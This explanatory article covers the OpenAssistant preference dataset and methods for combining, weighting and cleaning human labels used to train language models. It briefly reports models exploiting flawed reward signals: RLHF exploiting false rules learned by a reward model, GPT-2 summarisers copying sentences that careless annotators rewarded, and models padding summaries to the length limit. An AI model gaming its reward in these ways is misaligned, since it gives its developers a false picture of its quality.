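Falcon trained only on top-ranked threads had the highest Elo rating in the table, 82 points above ChatGPT, so it should win about 62% of their matches. But it scored 0.09 on HumanEval against ChatGPT's 0.72, and 0.26 on OpenAI Evals against 0.87. The LLaMA-30B SFT model had the lowest Elo, although it beat Pythia-12B on every other measure. The Elo ratings may reflect qualities that matter in conversation and that the other tests don't measure. They may also reflect a confident style. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistent rankings could mean that automatic tests are unsuitable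 for evaluating language models.

The two Falcon models differed in more than their ranking thresholds, so their Elo ratings don't show whether keeping only the best answers improves a model. Köpf and colleagues trained the lower-rated one on a mixture in which only about a third of the examples came from OpenAssistant. The rest came from datasets such as Vicuna, which contains answers written by language models, and collections of code and school mathematics. This extra data may explain both the model's lower Elo and its better results on programming and OpenAI Evals. A fair test of the rankings would compare Falcon trained on top-ranked threads with Falcon trained on the same number of randomly chosen threads.

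### Why RLHF helped so little

RLHF, the step that relied most directly on the volunteers' preferences, had mixed effects. It raised LLaMA-30B's Elo from 979 to 1068, a win rate of about 63% against the SFT version. The average on standard tests rose slightly and OpenAI Evals barely changed, but HumanEval fell from 0.20 to 0.15. That is a drop of about eight of its 164 problems, which could be partly chance. Many users reported that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely, but the gains were smaller and less uniform than those Ouyang and colleagues had reported for InstructGPT.

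Köpf and colleagues suggest that the difference lay partly in what people ranked, since OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly compared each other's replies instead of the model's. Suppose one volunteer answers the question about yellowing tomato leaves with a careful paragraph and another writes "too much water". From such pairs, a reward model learns to prefer complete answers to careless ones. But an SFT model is more likely to produce two fluent paragraphs, one of which recommends a fertiliser that does not exist, and the reward model was trained on few pairs like that.

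The team tested its reward models by measuring how often they predicted the better reply in pairs held back from training. Those pairs came from the same mostly human-written data, so the test could not reveal whether a reward model scored the language model's own answers badly.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not rule out others. The reward models also had relatively little data. At three preference pairs per tree, the training export would yield about 31,000 pairs across all its languages, though some trees had more. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with at least four ranked answers each, would yield about 200,000. Noise in the rankings could have contributed too, but Köpf and colleagues did not report how often rankers agreed. They planned to test their explanation by collecting rankings of their own SFT models' answers. A good test would keep the number of pairs and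 the annotators the same and change only who wrote the answers.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

The first version of the paper made the bolder claim that people in a preference study chose OpenAssistant's answers nearly as often as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT (48.3% against 51.7%). LAION announced the release under the heading "The world's best open-source Chat AI!"

*OpenAssistant*, an article on the German technology site heise online, gave two reasons for caution. OpenAssistant refused fewer requests than ChatGPT, which probably made it more popular. Some prompts had also produced results unusually favourable to OpenAssistant, and leaving them out reduced its share to about 40%. Jeremy Howard, the founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was among those who criticised the claim on Twitter.

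People who ask for help often prefer a mediocre answer to a refusal. LAION's guidelines encouraged volunteers to warn users about risky activities instead of refusing large categories of requests. Some people may therefore have voted for OpenAssistant because of this policy, and their votes are weak evidence of which model was more capable.

The final paper no longer includes the preference study. Its table gives Pythia-12B, from the model family used in the original comparison, an Elo of 997 against ChatGPT's 1110, which implies that Pythia would win about 34% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the earlier result, because the preference study used human judgments and the Elo scores came from a language model, and the version of Pythia may have changed. Still, the final paper reports that open models were close to ChatGPT on some tests and far behind on others, which is easier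 to defend than a claim of near parity.

### Guanaco and later uses

The best-known model trained on OpenAssistant data came from a different team. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with much less memory. The method compresses the original model to four bits per parameter, then trains only a small set of added parameters. For a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, this reduced the memory needed from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so the model could be fine-tuned on a single professional graphics card.

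Dettmers and colleagues trained their Guanaco models on only a small part of OpenAssistant. According to a copy of the training set's description hosted by AlphaNeural, the set contained 9,846 samples and included only the highest-rated paths through the conversation trees. They used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model or RLHF. Training the largest version took 24 hours on one GPU.

On the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 questions, the largest Guanaco model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. GPT-4 was the judge, and the percentage compares the scores it gave to each model, so it is not a win rate. In a tournament that GPT-4 also judged, Guanaco 65B had an Elo of 1022 and ChatGPT 966, a gap that implies a win rate of about 58%. GPT-4 itself was far ahead at 1348. (These ratings come from a different tournament from those of Köpf and colleagues, so the numbers can't be compared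 across the two papers.)

The published margin of error for each rating was only one point, which understates the uncertainty. Dettmers and colleagues averaged the ratings over 10,000 random orders of the matches, so the margin does not account for the small number of questions or for GPT-4's preferences as a judge. Human judges in the same study largely agreed with GPT-4 on the ranking of the models but strongly disagreed in some cases. The researchers warn that chatbot benchmarks cannot be trusted to measure performance accurately.

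Dettmers and colleagues also found that about 9,000 OpenAssistant samples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 samples from FLAN v2, another instruction dataset. They concluded that data quality matters far more than quantity. But the datasets also contain different kinds of text. OpenAssistant consists of open-ended conversations, which are what the benchmark tests, while FLAN v2 consists mostly of conventional language tasks. The paper acknowledges that a dataset's suitability for the task matters. The comparison also didn't test whether the volunteers' rankings had improved the selection, which would require training the same model on randomly chosen OpenAssistant threads.

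Even so, Guanaco suggests a better use for OpenAssistant's preferences than the one its founders had planned. Volunteers had ranked human-written replies, and Guanaco was trained to imitate the ones they ranked highly. The reward model had to apply the same preferences to replies written by a language model. With imitation, a bad ranking can still add a poor example to the training set, but it can't teach a reward model a false rule that RLHF then exploits.

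*OpenAssistant Dataset*, the documentation for the Forgather training framework, describes random walks through each tree in which the volunteers' quality ratings set the odds of taking each branch, so lower-rated replies can still appear in training, but less often. This keeps more variety than Guanaco's strict selection, though it also lets in more mistakes.

The original data are still in circulation and easy to use. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, part of a library for training models, downloads the April 2023 file of all trees, including abandoned ones, and discards conversations with only one turn. A separate training collection includes rows converted from OpenAssistant, such as a Spanish request for five capitals beginning with K. This reuse does not show how much the data improve a model that also trains on many other datasets.

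### Why the project ended

In April 2023, one of OpenAssistant's developers announced plans for better models, more RLHF, plugins and a text collection for training a language model from scratch (Stanley, 2023). Users of the free chat site could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which would have provided feedback on the model's own writing.

Six months later, on 24 October, Yannic Kilcher announced in a video that OpenAssistant was shutting down. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because others were using its dataset in their own training, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. The volunteers worked for free, but the project still needed people to coordinate it and computing power, which companies had donated for both training and the chat service.

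The two releases also suggest that volunteers were losing interest:

| | First release, April 2023 | Final release, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| Trees in the training export | 10,364 | 13,854 |
| Messages in the training export | 88,838 | 135,174 |

Excluding opening prompts, which the software limited, the dataset grew by about 1,100 messages a day before the first release and about 210 a day afterwards. Köpf and colleagues had noticed that many new contributors arrived when videos about OpenAssistant appeared. A project that depends on such attention can grow quickly, but running its servers and moderating its messages still take time and money after the attention fades. Willison does not mention a decline in contributions in his summary, so the decline may have been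 only part of the background to the decision to end the project.

The final dataset, OASST2, covers contributions up to 5 November 2023. Its training export has 34% more trees and 52% more messages than the first release, so volunteers had finished many conversations as well as adding prompts. But more than three-fifths of all trees were still waiting in the lottery. The training export contains 4,376 deleted messages, according to the accompanying statistics, although OpenAssistant describes it as free of spam and deleted messages. Developers who want only accepted messages should therefore check the review and deletion fields.

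## The case for combining many votes

OpenAssistant collected three rankings for each set of replies because it could not rely on any single volunteer. The argument for combining votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can be right more often than any individual voter. Combining votes doesn't require experts or knowing which annotators are reliable.

Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

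$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So three votes raise the accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and five raise it to 83.7%. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 55% of the time | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
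| 90% of the time | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

The combined vote of five ordinary volunteers can thus be as accurate as one person who is right 84% of the time, and an open project will usually find the five volunteers more easily.

The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that all the annotators are looking for it. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and that each of them is right more than half the time. The last assumption fails in the 40% row. If most people fall for a link that looks real, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong label.

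An average accuracy can also hide large differences between pairs. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and are guessing on the other half. Their average is still 70%, but taking the majority of three votes raises it only to 73.6%, because voting doesn't help on the pairs where they are guessing.

### Giving better annotators more weight

A simple majority gives a skilled annotator's vote no more weight than a beginner's, so it can be less accurate than the skilled annotator alone. Suppose a horticulturist who is right 90% of the time and two beginners who are each right 60% of the time compare two answers about yellowing tomato leaves. The majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, so the project would do better to ask only the horticulturist.

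The solution is to weight the votes. Let $p_j$ be the probability that annotator $j$ picks the better answer, and suppose that before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be better. A vote for A from this annotator is $p_j/(1-p_j)$ times as likely if A is better as it would be if B were. When errors are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

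$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_{j \text{ chose } A} w_j - \sum_{j \text{ chose } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \log \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The horticulturist's weight is log 9, or 2.20. Each beginner's is log 1.5, or 0.41, so the two together total 0.81. If both disagree with the horticulturist, the odds are still four to one that the horticulturist is right. It would take six beginners to outweigh the horticulturist.

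An annotator who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows this and reverses the votes.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate each annotator is. They can include test questions with known answers, but someone has to write them, and answering them takes time that annotators could have spent on new labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate annotators' accuracy without known answers. They developed it for medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently and nobody has the true version.

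Their method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each possible label for each possible truth. It then alternates between two steps. One uses the current matrices to estimate how likely each answer is to be the better one. The other uses those probabilities to recalculate the matrices. In symbols, the steps are

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{f_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} f_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}, \qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

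Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to pair $i$, $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that the true label of pair $i$ is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. $f_t$ is the overall frequency of true label $t$, which the method updates as the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all pairs. The products run over the annotators who labelled pair $i$, and the sums over $i$ run over the pairs that annotator $j$ labelled.

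Suppose Kim, Lee and Max judge the same 20 pairs. The table groups pairs that received the same votes, and its last column gives the result of one round.

| Kim | Lee | Max | Number of pairs | Majority | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 5 | A | 97% |
| A | A | B | 1 | A | 81% |
| A | B | A | 3 | A | 87% |
| B | A | A | 1 | A | 32% |
| B | B | B | 1 | B | 1% |
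| B | B | A | 5 | B | 8% |
| B | A | B | 3 | B | 5% |
| A | B | B | 1 | B | 44% |

The method can start by treating the majority as correct, which makes A better in ten pairs and B better in the other ten. Kim matches the majority in nine pairs of each group, and Lee in seven. Max matches it in nine of the pairs where A is better but only five where B is, perhaps because A appears on the left and Max often clicks on the left. Lee and Max have the same overall accuracy, 70%, but a vote for B from Max is more informative than a vote for A.

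For the pair where Kim chose B and the other two chose A, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 if A is better and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.135), or 32%, so the method selects B despite the majority vote for A. In the last row, Kim is again outvoted two to one, but the majority's choice, B, is still slightly more likely to be better because Max seldom chooses B when A is better.

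The next round counts each pair fractionally, so the pair at 32% counts as 0.32 of a pair where A is better and 0.68 of one where B is. Kim's two figures become 91% and 88%, while Lee's fall to 64% and 63%. Kim's choice now prevails for the pair in the last row as well. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing, a process Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that the first step, written in logarithms, is a weighted vote. A person's weight depends on which label they gave, rather than being fixed, so the method can correct for Max's habit.

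### Why agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem circular to grade annotators by labels that they supplied themselves. The method works because accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose three annotators agree as follows: the first and second on 66% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. If each is equally accurate whichever answer is better, then for any two of them

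$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

where $a_{12}$ is the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Three agreement rates give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution is 90%, 70% and 60%. With only two annotators, there is one equation for two unknowns. Hence the medical paper *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends three observers, since two can't reveal their own error rates.

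The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 30% and 40%, because three people who are usually wrong can agree exactly as often as three who are usually right. The data don't show which solution is true, so the method relies on the assumption that most people are right more often than not.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the approach on a large scale in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). They paid 228 crowd workers to choose the dictionary sense of a word as used in a sentence, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least four-fifths of its labels a probability above 99%. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for a label from trained students, which was no more informative.

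This is encouraging, but the certainty comes from the model, and there was no independent answer key to check it against. The workers were also a select group, with at least 20,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. And the sense of a word in a sentence is closer to a matter of fact than the quality of an answer.

### When the estimates go wrong

Estimates of an annotator's reliability are poor when that person has given few labels. Someone who clicks at random on ten pairs will get at least eight right about one time in 18, so roughly 55 out of a thousand such people would look like good annotators. OpenAssistant volunteers averaged about 46 tasks each, and only some of those were rankings, so the project could have estimated reliability well only for its most active members.

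The basic method also has no term for difficulty. An annotator who receives the hardest pairs will disagree with others more often and look careless. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that including difficulty would be more realistic, but they omitted it to keep the model simple.

The worst failure occurs when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose two volunteers always vote alike, because they have coordinated or share a blind spot, and are right 60% of the time. A third volunteer is always right, and therefore agrees with them on 60% of pairs. With these agreement rates, the equations above give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two and 60% for the third. A simple majority would also side with the two, but the reliability estimate also overrates them, which gives their votes too much weight on other pairs.

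### From repeated votes to scores

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels on the same item, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If the same answers appear in many different pairs, though, a developer can compare annotators through the answers' scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this with a model known as Crowd-BT, which adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

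$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(r(B) - r(A))$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that annotator $k$ reports a preference correctly rather than reversing it, and $r$ and $\sigma$ are the scores and the sigmoid function as before. If the tomato answers score 2 and 1, a perfectly reliable annotator chooses A 73% of the time. This falls to 68% when $q_k$ is 0.9, and when $q_k$ is 0.5 the annotator chooses at random. Fitting the model estimates the scores and the reliabilities together.

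Adjusting for workers' reliability helps more when the crowd is less reliable. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared several models on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, made by 4,091 workers. Ordinary Bradley–Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, Crowd-BT 79.17% and the researchers' own model 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already used test questions to remove spammers, so there was little left to correct. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard a text is to read, where nobody had reported such cleaning, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0%.

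The gap widened when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers. With spammers making up 44% of the crowd, the models that estimate reliability performed much better than ordinary Bradley–Terry. They also simulated spreading 25,000 comparisons over more workers, from 500 (50 comparisons each) to 8,000 (about three each). Every method became less accurate, and Crowd-BT declined faster than their own model. Reliability weighting is therefore most useful when a project has many bad annotators who each do a lot of work, and least useful when many annotators each cast only a few votes.

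### Reliability estimates before DPO

None of this shows that better labels produce a better language model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They ran Dawid and Skene's method on preference data before training with DPO, a combination they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

Huang and colleagues needed datasets that keep every annotator's label, and few public ones do. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, from a pool of 227 annotators that included some subject experts. The disagreement set of HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs with up to six labels each. The team used only the helpfulness judgements and converted them to three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

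RGPO estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, infers the most probable label for each pair and drops those it classifies as ties. It then weights each remaining pair in the DPO loss according to how much the reliable annotators agreed. By the published formula, if the annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50.

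The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model acting as judge picks the tested model's answers over those of a version of GPT-4, and its length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder questions.

| Training on MultiPref | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
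|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.28% | 36.90% |
| DPO, all votes equal | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| DPO, least confident votes removed | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO without weights on pairs | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

With the same human labels, ordinary DPO gained about five points over the original model on AlpacaEval 2, and RGPO gained about eight. Most of the difference came from the reliability estimates. Weighting the pairs by agreement added less than a point when combined with these estimates, and almost nothing on its own.

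The estimates also changed which pairs the model learned from. When all votes counted equally, 12% of the pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were ties. Under RGPO, the share rose to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trained on about a fifth fewer pairs, which probably explains why each pass through the data took a fifth less time. The smaller training set also makes the source of the gain harder to identify, because discarding doubtful pairs might help regardless of how a developer found them.

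Huang and colleagues addressed this by removing the labels that annotators had marked as unsure, which helped less. But that removed only 4% of the labels, a much smaller cut than RGPO's. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the narrowest simple majorities.

Across two models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures, RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The four losses were small and all involved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For example, with DPO on MultiPref, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. When one setting in the weighting formula was changed, Llama's length-controlled win rate varied between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern, a range as wide as the main improvement. The published settings also list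 only one random seed.

The HelpSteer2 results are weaker evidence. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They argue that these six stand-ins differ systematically, with estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. But the differences could come from the pairs, for instance if some positions are filled mostly on hard pairs. Training on this dataset also lowered Qwen's length-controlled win rate, though RGPO's better use of the votes made the drop smaller. The rate was 49.1% before training, 44.3% after DPO and 46.4% after RGPO.

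Labels were scarce even with real annotator identities. Most of the MultiPref annotators with very low scores had labelled only a few pairs, so their scores reflect a lack of evidence rather than bad judgement. Huang and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and trained only small sets of added parameters, so the effect on larger models is unknown.

### Using the model as another voter

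Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate annotator reliability during training rather than beforehand. Their method compares each label with the language model's current prediction, so one label per pair is enough. Suppose the model gives a label only a 20% chance of being right. If the annotator's estimated reliability is 90%, the method raises that chance to 69% and still mostly follows the label. If the estimated reliability is 60%, the chance rises only to 27%, and training mostly favors the opposite preference.

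On MultiPref, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, from 28.8% to 31.8%. Two teams have improved on DPO with this dataset by estimating which annotators are reliable. However, Cao and colleagues reported their largest gain over DPO, seven points for Mistral, on a dataset that doesn't identify annotators, where they treated all the labels as one person's. Telling annotators apart can't have produced that gain, so much of the benefit may come from distrusting individual labels.

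The approach also depends on the model being roughly right at the start. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. If the model and the annotator both favor invented links, the model's prediction will confirm the annotator's mistake.

### Reversing annotators who are consistently wrong

Down-weighting a saboteur is cautious but wastes information, because someone who always picks the worse answer reveals which one is better. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this information by learning a trust value for each annotator, which multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training follows the annotator's choices when the value is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative.

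They tested it with simulated annotators on movement tasks, not with people or language models. In one task, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, and one of four annotators always prefers the worse attempt. The method succeeded about 85% of the time. The best rival method, which tries to detect individual bad labels, succeeded about half as often, and standard training, which trusts all annotators equally, stayed near zero.

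The result depends on honest annotators outnumbering the saboteurs. When they did in simulations with ten annotators, the method recovered the right preferences about 99% of the time. With one honest annotator against three saboteurs, it failed in all 200 runs because it treated the saboteurs' votes as reliable and reversed the honest annotator's. This outcome is the second solution to the agreement equations, and more labels from the same people would not remove it.

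Annotators who consistently give wrong answers on purpose may also be rare. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of any in their data, though their workers were paid and screened, whereas an open project like OpenAssistant attracts trolls. Reversing a troll's votes helps little if the troll is wrong only some of the time, and in Hosseini and colleagues' simulations the method gave such annotators less weight.

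Reversing votes also makes it riskier to assume a single right answer. If most voters prefer the quick fix, a gardener who always prefers the full list of causes casts the same votes as a saboteur. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences.

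## The case for filtering and for fewer, better labels

Combining votes leaves bad labels in the data and relies on good ones to outnumber them. Developers can instead keep bad labels out by supervising annotators more closely or deleting doubtful pairs before training. The argument for this is that a wrong label is worse than a missing one, because it can offset two or three correct labels on similar pairs. Supervision can also fix mistakes that most annotators share, which extra votes only reinforce. If this is right, a project should prefer a small, clean dataset to a large, noisy one. Guanaco's success with fewer than 10,000 OpenAssistant samples seems to support this.

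### What OpenAI changed between 2019 and 2020

OpenAI learned this lesson on an early project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and explained the task with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Annotators picked the best of four summaries, and the main models were trained on 60,000 of these choices.

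The annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

Copying does have a merit, since a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 60 of these summaries, they found 55 accurate, compared with 27 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. However, this doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to what people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it is quick. The researchers noticed too late, partly because the model trained while labels were still arriving, so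 some of a poor annotator's labels had already gone into training by the time Scale identified that person.

OpenAI changed almost everything about the labelling for its next project. According to its blog post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reports that OpenAI gave the contractors paid training and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The researchers held office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers. They collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check the work before training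 on it.

In 2019, an annotator and a researcher picked the same summary of a Reddit post 46% of the time, well below the rate of about 60% for two researchers. In 2020, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The percentages are not comparable across the two years because annotators chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020.

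The annotators' taste also changed. The 2019 annotators preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, while the 2020 annotators rated such copied summaries poorly. On news articles both groups preferred the opening sentences, with some justification. The researchers examined 20 cases where the 2020 annotators had a strong preference, and found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article.

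Close supervision didn't remove every shared bias. The 2020 annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models learned to write up to the length limit. Adjusting for length cut the larger model's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%. OpenAI changed the pay, selection, training and instructions at once, and used bigger models, so we can't tell from the results which change mattered most.

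The same paper warns about deleting labels afterwards, because doing so generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still better than having no label, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help. When annotators are well trained, many of the labels that a filter removes are probably right.

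### Testing and paying annotators

Paying per task rewards annotators for rushing. If a platform pays 30 cents per comparison, an annotator who spends two minutes on each earns $9 an hour, while one who spends 20 seconds earns $54. Hourly pay removes this incentive but gives annotators no reason to work quickly, which is presumably why OpenAI also required a minimum speed.

Developers can also hide test questions with known answers among the real ones and drop annotators who do badly. The pass mark involves a trade-off. With 20 test questions, the chances of passing are:

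| Annotator | Pass mark of 12 | Pass mark of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 25% | 2% |
| Is right 70% of the time | 89% | 42% |
| Is right 90% of the time | almost 100% | 99% |

The stricter mark removes nearly all the guessers, but also more than half of the honest annotators who are right 70% of the time. Their votes would have been useful in a majority vote. More test questions would separate the groups better.

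Test questions need answers that nobody disputes, so they catch carelessness better than poor judgement. Someone who always believes invented links will pass unless one of the questions contains one. Scale used hidden benchmark questions in 2019, and the copying problem still arose. A volunteer project cannot withhold pay, but it can still use hidden questions and ignore the votes of people who fail them.

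### How filters find bad labels

The simplest filter keeps only the pairs on which several annotators agree. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will be unanimous on 37% of pairs, and the unanimous label will be right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority vote. The filter therefore raises accuracy by discarding 63% of the pairs, after the project has collected three votes on each.

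When a pair has only one label, one way to check it is to train a reward model on the dataset and calculate the reward gap, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A negative gap means that the label contradicts what the model learned from the rest of the data. Removing labels with negative gaps works well for isolated mistakes. But if most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it too, and the filter will remove the few correct labels.

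A committee of reward models trained on other data avoids that problem, unless its members have the same weakness. The developer can remove a pair if most of the committee prefers the rejected answer, or only if all of it does. A third option is to have an AI judge score both answers. The developer can also flip a suspicious pair's label instead of removing the pair.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned versions of four preference datasets, then had a separate reward model score the answers. The average scores for some of the methods were:

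| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
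| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the best score on all four datasets and was the only method that improved on the original data every time. Removing these pairs also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 11 of 16 tests with other base models. Keeping only 6,000 prompts, without checking any labels, beat the full dataset on three of the four, although the difference on HelpSteer2 was tiny. These results support the view that quality matters more than volume.

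However, across the 13 methods and four datasets, the cleaned data gave a lower score than the original in 30 of 52 cases. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, removing more of the pairs with small reward gaps lowered the score at every step from 10% to 40%. In the committee results for PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing every pair that most of them rejected raised it to 8.48. The unanimous rule removes only some of the pairs that the majority rule removes, so if both simply removed bad labels, the unanimous rule should have helped a little or done nothing. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from unstable training.

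### AI filters and AI evaluators

Reward models chose the winning dataset, and another reward model judged the result. Yeh and Li kept the evaluator out of the committee, but that doesn't make it independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the 20 top models on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li drew their committee from the top of that leaderboard, and their evaluator is one of the related models that Liu and colleagues name. If these models all give higher scores to long answers with bullet points, the committee will keep pairs that favour such answers, the trained model will write them, and the evaluator will score them highly.

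Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on the cleaned and original data. It judged the model trained on data cleaned by the majority filter at least as good as the original-data model for 65 to 77% of prompts, depending on the dataset. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. Each comparison used only 200 prompts. People checked 50 of GPT-4o's judgements on one dataset and largely agreed with them.

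Still, circularity doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o was used for both filtering and evaluation, so its filter should have had an advantage, but it had some of the lowest success rates on two of the datasets. A better test would have people who had no part in the filtering compare the final models' answers on a large sample of prompts.

### When to flip a label

Removing suspicious pairs gave a higher average score than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons in PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee flagged and found that many had bad prompts. Some users only said hello, or asked for product descriptions without naming any products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so the model learns little from the pair in either order. Some flagged labels were also correct, and flipping them made them wrong.

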